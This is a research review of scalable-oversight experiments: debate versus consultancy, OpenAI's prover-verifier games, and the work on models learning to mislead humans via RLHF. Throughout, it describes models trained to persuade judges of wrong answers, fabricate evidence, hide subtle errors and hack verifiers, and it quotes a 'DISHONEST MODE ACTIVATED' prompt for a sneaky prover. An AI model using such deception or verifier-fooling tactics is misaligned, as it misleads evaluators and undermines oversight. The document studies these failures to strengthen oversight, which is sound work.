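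Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, a baseline that NYU researchers had introduced in experiments with human debaters. Bowman reported that judgments in those experiments were about 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) had also used the baseline, but they selected persuasive arguments without training the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant with the same method as their debater. The consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time, and its reward was the judge's confidence in that answer. They then tested the consultant in three formats.

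| Format | What the judge sees | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Arguments for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Arguments for each answer separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Arguments for both answers together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers together, with replies | 77% |

Most of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate disappears when the judge hears both sides together. The replies seem to have added little, since the judge was just as accurate in one-turn debates, where nobody could reply. This result fits poorly with the theory of debate, which depends on one player exposing the other's errors.

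Training made the consultant more convincing without making the judge more accurate. The judge accepted the supervised consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained one's about half the time. Flat accuracy may sound harmless here, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Let c be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The consultant defends each kind equally often, so

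consultant's win rate = (c + w) / 2

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2

If accuracy stays at 68% while the consultant's win rate rises from 36% to 50%, the judge's acceptance rate must rise from 54% to 68% for correct answers and from 18% to 32% for wrong ones. The consultant would then have become much better at persuading the judge to accept wrong answers, and the accuracy curve would not show it. Part of the increase would come from the judge no longer being too suspicious of the consultant, since accepting about half of the answers is reasonable when half are correct. Even so, the acceptance rate would have risen by 14 percentage points for wrong answers, as much as for correct ones.

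The debater and the consultant also diverged in how much they quoted. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the supervised model did. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this trend was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to a different judge, an unmodified GPT-4o. The two judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for the debate checkpoints and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultant had apparently learned quirks of the judge it trained against, while the debater's skill carried over to the other judge. But both judges are OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses.

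The one-turn experiments isolate the effect of training, because debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the model that writes the speeches was trained. An interim report, *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), had found no significant difference between them with older models (p = 0.38). In the later experiments, every debate checkpoint from the second half of training led to more accurate judgments than every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have helped even when the debaters could not answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one, so debaters have less reason to make unsupported claims.

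### A single-player contrast with human evaluators

Consultancy forces a model to defend wrong answers, but in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) let models choose their own answers and trained them without an opponent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict what people will approve of, then trains a language model to score well on it.

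Wen and colleagues trained one model on two-option QuALITY questions and another on programming problems. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, a general one based on the public's preferences between chatbot answers and a task-specific one based on human verdicts on QuALITY arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitates the quick checks people make.

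The researchers then had people evaluate the models' answers from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes for a reading question, with the story available, and ten minutes for a program. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but evaluators' approval rose.

| Experiment | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
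|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it answered correctly cannot explain the increase. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests after it. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

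In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code for these experiments. The code cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to find the answer in about 86% to 88% of the reading examples. The reward models did not see the stories at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

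They then reran the general-reward experiment with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the experiments with human evaluators or rerun the other two training setups. In the programming experiment, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

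Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They argued that shortened inputs are common in practice and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates supervisors who have no time to read it. Their argument supports the view that such a setup could occur, but it does not show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

The human measurements still describe what happened to these particular models. They show that people can become worse at judging a model's answers as it trains, even while they approve more of them. But a reading model that cannot see the relevant part of the story can do little to earn more reward except become more persuasive. The NYU consultant was in a similar position because it could not switch to the correct answer. Both setups are therefore severe tests of training without an opponent, and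 they probably exaggerate what would happen to a model that could earn reward by being right.

### Why two stages can show a direction but not a limit

The NYU debater was stronger at the end of training than at the start, and the judge was more accurate with it. These results are limited evidence of where further training would lead, because the debater's opponent had changed only once.

Merging old and new data can slow a cycle enough that two stages look like convergence. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the first model always plays rock. A new player trained against it learns paper. If the next player trains on the merged data, half rock and half paper, its best choice is still paper. After two stages, the player appears to have settled on a strategy that beats the original. But paper keeps accumulating in the data, and by the third or fourth stage scissors becomes the better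 choice.

Similarly, the 4-point rise in judge accuracy could belong to a curve that keeps climbing, one that soon levels off, or one that peaks and then falls once the debaters learn to confuse the judge. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge the last possibility by mentioning "obfuscated arguments", in which a debater defends a wrong answer with reasoning so long and complicated that the honest side cannot give a simple rebuttal.

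The training method also limited how much judge hacking could appear. In each stage of DPO, the NYU debater learned from speeches an earlier model had written, so no judge saw or rewarded any new trick it developed during that stage. In online reinforcement learning, the current model writes new arguments at every step, so training can quickly reinforce anything that fools the judge. Anthropic's debater trained online and soon learned to exploit a frozen judge's preferences in phrasing. The two projects also used different models and judges, so the method may not be the only reason the NYU team saw nothing similar.

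Neither team ran a fresh-attacker test, but the NYU researchers checked an earlier version of their judge against two "suffix attacks" that had worked on the unmodified GPT-4 Turbo. The attacks had no effect after fine-tuning.

### What later runs changed

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the NYU researchers said the main gap in this work was that debate had made the supervisor more accurate, while the eventual aim is to train models that give more accurate answers themselves. The experiments could not test this because they assigned each debater one of two fixed answers to defend.

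The 2026 debate runs use open-ended answers, so the proposer must work out a solution, which may be right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues list how their run differs from the two earlier projects. Their critic has no assigned answer to defend, and they use reinforcement learning, whereas the NYU team used DPO. Their baseline is a single model that gives the judge its own solution, which is closer to ordinary training than a consultant that must argue for a wrong answer half the time.

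They also trained a much stronger model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and updated all of its weights, whereas the NYU team had trained only a small set of added weights to save memory. A stronger model is better at finding both correct answers and the judge's weaknesses.

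## OpenAI's prover-verifier rounds, 2024

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions got longer because the model began solving each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less heavily optimised ones. The problem was worst on questions the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to be able to check the work.

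OpenAI's prover-verifier game uses a verifier much smaller than the prover to stand in for a human reader. Both players see the whole problem, and the prover's only advantage is ability. In the reading-comprehension debates, the debaters' advantage was that they could see a story the judge could not.

### One round, step by step

The researchers took problems from GSM, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and added 100,000 examples generated with ChatGPT. They split the problems at random into two halves, one for training provers and one for training verifiers, so the verifier could not have memorised the answers to the problems it scored during prover training. In the main run, the prover's pretraining used about 1,000 times as much computation as the verifier's.

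Each round starts with the verifier. It gives every solution a score V, which can be any number, and learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. Its loss for a pair is

−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first solution is the correct one. If the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.70. A second term, proportional to V², keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, the verifier could add any constant to all its scores for a problem at no cost.

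This loss trains the verifier to rank solutions but sets no score threshold for accepting one. The researchers therefore counted the verifier as fooled when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones.

The prover trains next. A single language model plays both roles, and the instructions differ only in an extra passage for the sneaky role. Headed "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED", it asks for a subtle flaw as a "study aid" and threatens negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. For each problem, the training program picks one of the roles at random and the prover writes a batch of solutions. The verifier scores them, and the program subtracts the batch's average score from each:

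V′ = V − average V in the batch

Kirchner and colleagues call the reward "signed relative convincingness". It has three cases:

- if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role, reward = V′
- if V′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role, reward = −V′
- if V′ is zero or below, reward = −1

A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. Suppose a batch of four solutions scores 3, 1, 0 and −2, for an average of 0.5. The same batch would earn these rewards in each role:

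| Verifier's score | V′ | Answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | Wrong | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −2.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses most for the wrong solution that the verifier scored highest. It also loses a full point for the third solution, which is right but scores below average. If the second solution had been wrong, the prover would have lost only half a point for it. The prover can therefore lose less for a mildly convincing wrong answer than for an unconvincing right one.

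Kirchner and colleagues proved that the verifier-first version of their game reaches an equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. The proof assumes that every solution that fits the prover's role earns more than any that does not, and that provers can produce every possible solution. The training run falls outside this theory because the researchers deliberately dropped the first assumption. They put convincingness ahead of role in the reward because training behaved better that way than with a reward that followed the theory.

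### What carries over between rounds

At the end of each round, the researchers discarded the trained weights and began the next round with the same initial verifier and prover. Only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier changed. In round 0, all of these solutions came from the untrained prover. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replaced some of them, with an equal share for each earlier round and equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each source. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stayed constant, so if a later verifier is harder to fool, the reason must be the solutions it trained on.

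In continuous training, by contrast, each player's weights depend on all the training so far. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *Right in the Right Way*, rewarding a model for outputs that were correct and that a second model, the discriminator, judged to be human work. They kept retraining the discriminator alongside it. A player that never restarts can gradually lose a defence it no longer needs, a failure that Irving and colleagues predicted for debate.

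Resetting the weights alone would not stop a cycle. A fresh verifier trained only on the latest attacks would not have learned to detect earlier ones, and the next prover could go back to them. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes this problem in work on making computer-generated images look real. A discriminator trained only on recent images stopped detecting older flaws, and the image generator could start producing them again. The remedy was to draw half of each training batch from a store of earlier images.

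Experiments with games support the same conclusion. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), almost every checkpoint from plain self-play alternated between wins and losses against earlier and later checkpoints. Training against past opponents helped, but players with fewer past opponents to train against struggled to beat all their earlier versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes fictitious self-play, in which a player trains against an even mixture of all its past opponents. This prevents such cycles, but much of the training is against weak opponents. OpenAI's verifier trained on a similar mixture, while each prover faced only the current verifier.

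To see what the mixture can do, suppose a sneaky prover has three tricks, and finds trick A after 100 training steps, B after 200 and C after 400. It starts over each round and uses the first trick that works.

| Round | Verifier trained on the latest attack only | Verifier trained on all past attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, after 100 steps | A, after 100 steps |
| 1 | B, after 200 steps | B, after 200 steps |
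| 2 | A, after 100 steps | C, after 400 steps |
| 3 | B, after 200 steps | No trick works |

In the middle column, the game cycles and the number of steps to exploit rises and falls. In the last column, the number rises until the prover runs out of tricks, assuming the verifier can learn all three defences at once. If it can learn only two, it must drop one in round 3, and if it drops A, the number of steps falls back to 100. The first three rounds would look the same in both cases, so a short run of rising counts cannot rule out a cycle longer than the run. The fixed size of the mixture adds to this concern because each past round's share shrinks as rounds accumulate.

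Resetting the prover makes the step counts comparable, since every sneaky prover starts from the same weights. It also means that each sneaky prover has to relearn everything that earlier ones learned.

### Within and across rounds

During each round, the verifier's scores for both the helpful and the sneaky prover rose steadily. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose too, then fell towards the end of the round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the decline happened because the two provers share their weights, so learning to write wrong solutions in one role affects the other. The sneaky prover's accuracy eventually fell below 10%, as intended.

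The researchers ended a round when the verifier scored the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Every round that ended this way therefore ended in a loss for the verifier, with a gap of about zero between the two scores, whether or not the game was settling. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to reach that point could still vary, and it increased from round to round.

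Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, also measure a reward model's robustness by how long training against it takes to produce reward hacking, which they call the only known reliable measure. Their schedule resembles OpenAI's too. In each round they trained an attacker, added its successful attacks to the data and retrained the reward model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. Ordinary training against the resulting models could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

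OpenAI describes its whole run as ending once the sneaky prover could no longer convince the verifier. This does not establish convergence, since the prover may have needed more training.

The sneaky prover's errors also appear to have become more confined to one place in each solution. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of its solutions. Over the rounds, the average rating rose while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. One solution from round 3 calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with gallons that each cover 400. The reasoning is sound except that 1,150 divided by 400 comes out as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which adds an extra gallon and makes the final answer wrong. Another solution from round 3 contains the more obvious error that November has 11 days.

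If the two provers write in different styles, the sneaky prover's style can become the kind of "tell" that Anil and colleagues warned about. To test for this, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which prover had written a solution. By the end of the first round its guesses were almost perfect, but in the last round they stayed close to chance. Later verifiers therefore could rely less on style. The test covers only features that a very small model can detect, but a weak verifier would be most likely to use those features.

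### Attacks by provers trained only to deceive

Step counts in the main run may also have risen because the helpful and sneaky provers share weights. Learning to be helpful could have slowed the sneaky prover down, even if the verifier was no better. Kirchner and colleagues therefore ran fresh-attacker tests on the verifiers from five rounds, using new provers that had only the sneaky task.

The attacks used three rewards. The first was signed relative convincingness, as in the main run. The second rewarded only incorrect solutions, in proportion to the verifier's score, and gave every correct solution the same penalty. With either of these, an attack succeeded when 95% of the prover's solutions were incorrect and these scored as high as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The third reward was the verifier's score alone, regardless of correctness. With this reward,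 an attack succeeded if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which would mean that pursuing a higher score was leading the prover away from correct answers.

The attackers needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against those from rounds after round 0. The main run used verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute. Two of the attacks could still fool verifiers of that size until round 4. One used the main run's reward, and the other used only the verifier's score.

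These results rule out shared weights as the whole explanation. They also show some generalisation, because two of the rewards differed from the one that produced the verifiers' training data. The attackers had a reasonable amount of time, since each training round in this experiment lasted a fixed 4,000 steps and an attacker could train for twice as long as the provers that the verifier had learned from. The main run instead ended each round when the sneaky prover succeeded, but Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between the two schedules.

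Some of the increase in robustness across rounds may come from how the researchers tuned the training. The hyperparameter they tuned most was the share of each past round in the verifier's data, and they chose it according to whether robustness rose across rounds. They did this for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, so the rise at that size shows that a suitable mixture exists but is weaker evidence of how a typical mixture would perform. The stronger result at a hundredth is better evidence because the researchers reused the same mixture without tuning it again. They reported no repeats with different seeds at either size.

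The task may also have been easy for a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the problems are simple and their solutions fairly standard. A model that can almost solve such problems unaided needs little help from a prover to spot a wrong answer. The smaller verifier, which is closer to the situation the method is meant for, stayed exploitable for longer.

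Research on Go shows that how robust a system appears can depend heavily on the attacker used to test it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it learned to defend itself. The final version won most games against the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, which by the usual standards of cross-play indicated steady progress. The researchers then trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint of an older one, so that it might find a different strategy. With less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, the new adversary won 81% of games against the final version at a moderate search setting.

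OpenAI's verifiers, at least at the larger size, passed the kind of test that KataGo failed. But all three attacks used reinforcement learning on the verifier's score, and the budget was 8,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues list other common attacks that a fuller evaluation would include, some of which use the verifier's internal workings. Their evidence supports the claim that the verifier became harder to fool over five rounds, for attackers of this type and with this budget.

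The five rounds of rising counts do not show that the game had reached an equilibrium, because a game that will later cycle can produce the same early counts as one that settles, as happens in the first three rounds of the small example. The resets would make this fairly easy to investigate. A researcher could add one more round of solutions to the mixture, retrain both players, and see whether they behaved as before. A researcher could also use cross-play, testing later sneaky solutions against earlier verifiers and earlier solutions against later ones. Kirchner and colleagues reported neither comparison.

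*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern in an independent reproduction with small open models. The reproduction included some changes to speed up the method, such as telling the sneaky prover the correct answer. As at OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round. In round 4, the sneaky prover still had not matched the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the training data, and the researchers stopped there. The increasing difficulty is therefore less likely to be specific to OpenAI's models, though here too the sneaky prover had limited training time.

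Kirchner and colleagues also measured how well each verifier could pick out correct solutions from the helpful prover of the same round. They gave the verifier n solutions to a problem, half of them correct, and recorded how often the one it scored highest was correct, a measure called "balanced best-of-n" accuracy. Random choice would succeed half the time. A larger n makes the test harder in one way, because there are more incorrect solutions and the verifier can fail by scoring just one of them too high. Accuracy rose over the rounds.

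Fixing the share of correct solutions at half removes the effect of the prover's rising accuracy. But each verifier judged a different prover's work, so the gain could have come from verifiers getting better at checking or from the helpful prover's solutions getting easier to check. Only the first would make the verifier harder to deceive. Scoring one fixed set of solutions with every verifier would have distinguished the two explanations.

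### Human evaluations

The researchers then tested whether solutions that are easy for a small verifier to check are also easy for people to check. In the main study, 75 contractors judged whether solutions to GSM test problems were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The solutions came from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the untrained prover, and from two stages of the model trained only for correctness. Each contractor saw a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions from each source in random order. To limit learning and fatigue, contractors got no feedback on their judgements and worked for at most four hours. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

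Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the untrained prover's solutions, although training had made the prover much better at mathematics. Since accuracy had risen to reach that level, solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to judge than the untrained prover's. Legibility seems to have dropped when training began and then returned to about its starting level.

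This study measures only how well people catch unintentional errors, because its incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes, which nobody had optimised to mislead. It also leaves out about a third of the problems in each round, where 128 attempts had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions.

The evidence on deceptive solutions comes from an earlier pilot study, in which contractors' accuracy on the sneaky prover's work fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call this study "potentially flawed". Only ten contractors took part, and they had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have improved their judgment in later rounds, which could have hidden part of a real decline, while fatigue would have worsened it and could have produced a decline on its own. The paper's abstract reports the fall in accuracy without this caveat.

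If the fall is real, it matters for the method's purpose, because the verifier was getting harder to fool while people were getting easier to fool with the attacks that remained. A sneaky prover like this may be useful for training critics, as the researchers suggest. But people would then have reason to rely on the trained verifier as well as their own reading, because training had made only the verifier more robust.

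### The legibility tax

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax, the accuracy that a model gives up so that others can check its work. According to OpenAI, the game produced half the improvement that training for correctness alone did. Kim and Lee put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, which would mean that the prover started at about 40%.

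The true loss of accuracy from training for legibility could be smaller than measured. In OpenAI's game, the prover reasons and explains in the same text, so any pressure to write simply also limits how it can think. The model used for comparison was also trained well past the point where its solutions stopped making sense. An earlier checkpoint would have been less accurate but easier to read, though Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose one.

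Results from newer models suggest that the tension between accuracy and legibility extends beyond this game. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning on outcomes may give models no incentive to reason legibly. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this by giving weaker models the opening parts of stronger models' reasoning and checking whether they could finish the problems. Across 12 open models, reasoning from the more accurate ones tended to be slightly less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one exception, as its reasoning helped most and it was the third most accurate. The study also tested whether weaker models could continue the reasoning, which is different from catching errors in it.

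Kirchner and colleagues proposed using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee built a game with this split. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it. A faithful translator then learned to rewrite the solver's solutions convincingly without changing the answers, while a sneaky translator learned to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

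| Model in Kim and Lee's experiment | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the reproduced OpenAI game | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost the entire tax, while the prover in the reproduced game kept only about a quarter of the solver's gain. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator could work from a finished solution, which may also explain part of the difference. The translator preserves the solver's mistakes, so about 43% of its answers are wrong and the verifier still has to catch them. The translator's solutions became shorter and better organised over eight rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge them more accurately.

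## When the reward or the verifier's size was changed in the OpenAI experiments

In OpenAI's main run, each new sneaky prover needed more training steps than the last before its wrong answers convinced the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game with two other rewards and with verifiers of several sizes. In some of these variants, the number of steps needed fell between rounds or did not rise, so the main run's steady progress depended partly on its choice of reward and verifier size.

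### Putting correctness ahead of convincingness

The main run's reward put convincingness ahead of the prover's role. A variant called "correctness-gated convincingness" reverses that order. If V is the verifier's score for a solution, then

- if the solution fits the role, reward = V
- if it does not, reward = −2

The researchers chose −2 because almost every solution scored higher than that. A solution that fits the role therefore earns more than one that doesn't, as their equilibrium proof assumes.

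The table compares the two rewards for a sneaky prover, in a batch of four solutions with an average score of zero.

| Sneaky prover's solution | Verifier's score | Main run's reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and convincing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right and convincing | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The gated reward gives the sneaky prover a point for making an unconvincing solution wrong, which earns it nothing in the main run. The prover can therefore raise its reward immediately by writing wrong answers of any quality. This fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that the sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly, while its convincingness rose more slowly than in the main run.

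The OpenAI researchers trained each prover until its incorrect sneaky solutions scored as high as its correct helpful ones and fewer than 5% of its sneaky answers were correct. As in the main run, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The number of training steps a prover needed to exploit the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3, so the verifier became easier to fool over those rounds despite more training. The number rose again from round 5.

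### Did the verifier learn style?

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise the styles rather than the errors. After round 0, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from the helpful role and most of the incorrect ones from the sneaky role. Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions does not change this. To fool the verifier, the next sneaky prover then needs only a style that the verifier does not associate with wrong answers, which is probably easier to find than a well-hidden mistake.

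Their test for distinct styles supports this. A very small model could no longer tell the two roles apart by the last round of the main run, but it could throughout the run with the gated reward.

This is good evidence that the verifier could have used style as a shortcut, but not that it did. A more direct test would use right and wrong solutions from the same role, so that style would be little help in telling them apart. The balanced best-of-n measure does this with the helpful prover's solutions, and accuracy on it rose in the main run. If the verifier in the gated run relied on style, it should score poorly on this measure.

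Kim and Lee's translator game suggests that a flat penalty for solutions that do not fit the role does no harm by itself. Their reward also gives −2 to such solutions, but it gives −2 to those with below-average scores too, so a translator gains nothing from an unconvincing solution that merely fits its role. The sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1. This is a single comparison in a different game, but it is consistent with the problem coming from rewarding a prover for its role before it has learned to convince the verifier.

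### Cycling, slow learning or noise

Step counts alone cannot establish that the gated run was cycling, although its fall and rise looks like it. If the counts were pure noise, round 3 would be lower than round 1 half the time, and the counts would fall from each round to the next across those three rounds one time in six. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports high variability between seeds on standard control tasks, so a single run of this game could easily contain a dip that a second run would lack.

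Kirchner and colleagues mention that the verifier may have needed more rounds to become robust. In that case, the early verifiers learned superficial cues, and the rise from round 5 began when verifiers started to learn about errors. The rise could also be the upswing of a cycle.

A true cycle would require the sneaky provers to return to earlier exploits. OpenAI writes that, in its method, once an exploit enters the verifier's training data, it no longer convinces the verifier in the next round. This would prevent the provers from reusing an exploit immediately, but not two or three rounds later.

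Three measurements would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Several seeds | Old attacks scored by later verifiers | Extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Most runs have dips, perhaps at different rounds | Some verifiers accept attacks that earlier ones rejected | Step counts keep rising and falling |
| Slow learning | Most runs start slowly, then improve | Later verifiers go on rejecting old attacks | Step counts rise and stay high |
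| Noise | Dips come and go with the seed | No consistent loss of old defences | Dips have no regular pattern |

The middle column is a form of cross-play. It needs no new training if the researchers have kept the verifiers and the sneaky solutions, so it takes the least compute of the three.

The comparison should include attacks from later rounds as well as old ones, and preferably attacks from other runs. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* recounts an earlier experiment in which predator and prey robots evolved against an archive of all past champions. The robots kept getting better against the archive, but ended up less effective than robots that evolved without one. A verifier that trains on every past attack could likewise keep all its old defences while new attacks get no harder to find.

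### Rewarding the prover only for convincing

In another variant, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the helpful and sneaky roles and made the verifier's score the whole reward. They call this iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Ordinary RLHF rewards a model in much the same way, except that the verifier here learns from known answers instead of human preferences.

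Each round ended when the prover's accuracy averaged below 20% over 80 steps. By then the prover had over-optimised, which means it had been trained towards a higher score at the expense of correctness. The researchers then collected solutions from all the checkpoints in that round, half of them correct, and mixed them into the next verifier's training data. Every round was therefore a deliberate case of judge hacking, and the number of steps before accuracy collapsed measures how long the verifier resisted it.

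The verifiers ranged from a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to the same amount. In later rounds, provers generally trained for longer before collapsing. The exception was the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, which lost some of its earlier robustness. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before a prover could train for 8,000 steps without collapsing.

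This robustness did not always extend to other attacks. The researchers trained sneaky-only provers against verifiers of two sizes, with about a thousandth and three thousandths of the prover's compute, using the main run's reward and the gated reward. The number of steps the provers needed to exploit the verifiers rose across rounds in some cases but not in others, whereas the main run's verifiers became harder to fool with all three rewards. Training with a dedicated deceiver may therefore produce a broader defence than training against a prover that becomes deceptive only because deception is rewarded.

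Balanced best-of-n accuracy also rose for the verifier with 0.3% of the prover's compute. But contractors' accuracy did not change significantly when they judged solutions from the first three rounds. These judgements come from the flawed pilot study with ten contractors, which could have missed a real effect. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they lack evidence that goodharting training makes solutions more legible to people.

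### A similar loop with repeated seeds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a similar loop with multiple random seeds, eight for most versions. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers from the current language model. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on those labels and trained the language model against it.

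Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but was still present in the fourth, and for most versions the gains became smaller after the third. Keeping all the data from every round gave the best results. A fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds, which is closer to OpenAI's mixture, did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. OpenAI's verifiers might therefore have become more robust if their training data had grown with each round.

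Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the language model from the same weights each round, as OpenAI did with its prover. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. They also tried starting each round from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights. This version improved on average, but seeds that had over-optimised badly did not recover, so a single run could have shown either steady progress or permanent failure.

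Wolf and colleagues also give a precise meaning to convergence in this kind of loop. Let D(φ) be the distribution of answers that a language model produces after training against the reward model φ. The reward model φ* is "performatively stable" if

φ* = the φ with the lowest average loss on D(φ*)

Training a language model against φ* and then retraining the reward model on the results gives φ* back. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model leads to a correspondingly small change in the answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. The two-trick game is an extreme case, because the attacker's best response jumps from one trick to the other as soon as the verifier's guard passes 50%.

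### Verifiers that are too small or too large

With the main run's reward, the course of training looked much the same when the verifier had between about 1/1000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute, but it changed outside that range.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Main run's reward | Verifier's score as the only reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility | Smaller benefit |
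| 1/1,000 | More steps to exploit in later rounds | Smaller benefit, with some slipping back |
| About 1/300 to 1/100 | Much the same course as at 1/1,000 | Largest benefit |
| Equal | No gain in robustness, strong provers, poor legibility | Smaller benefit |

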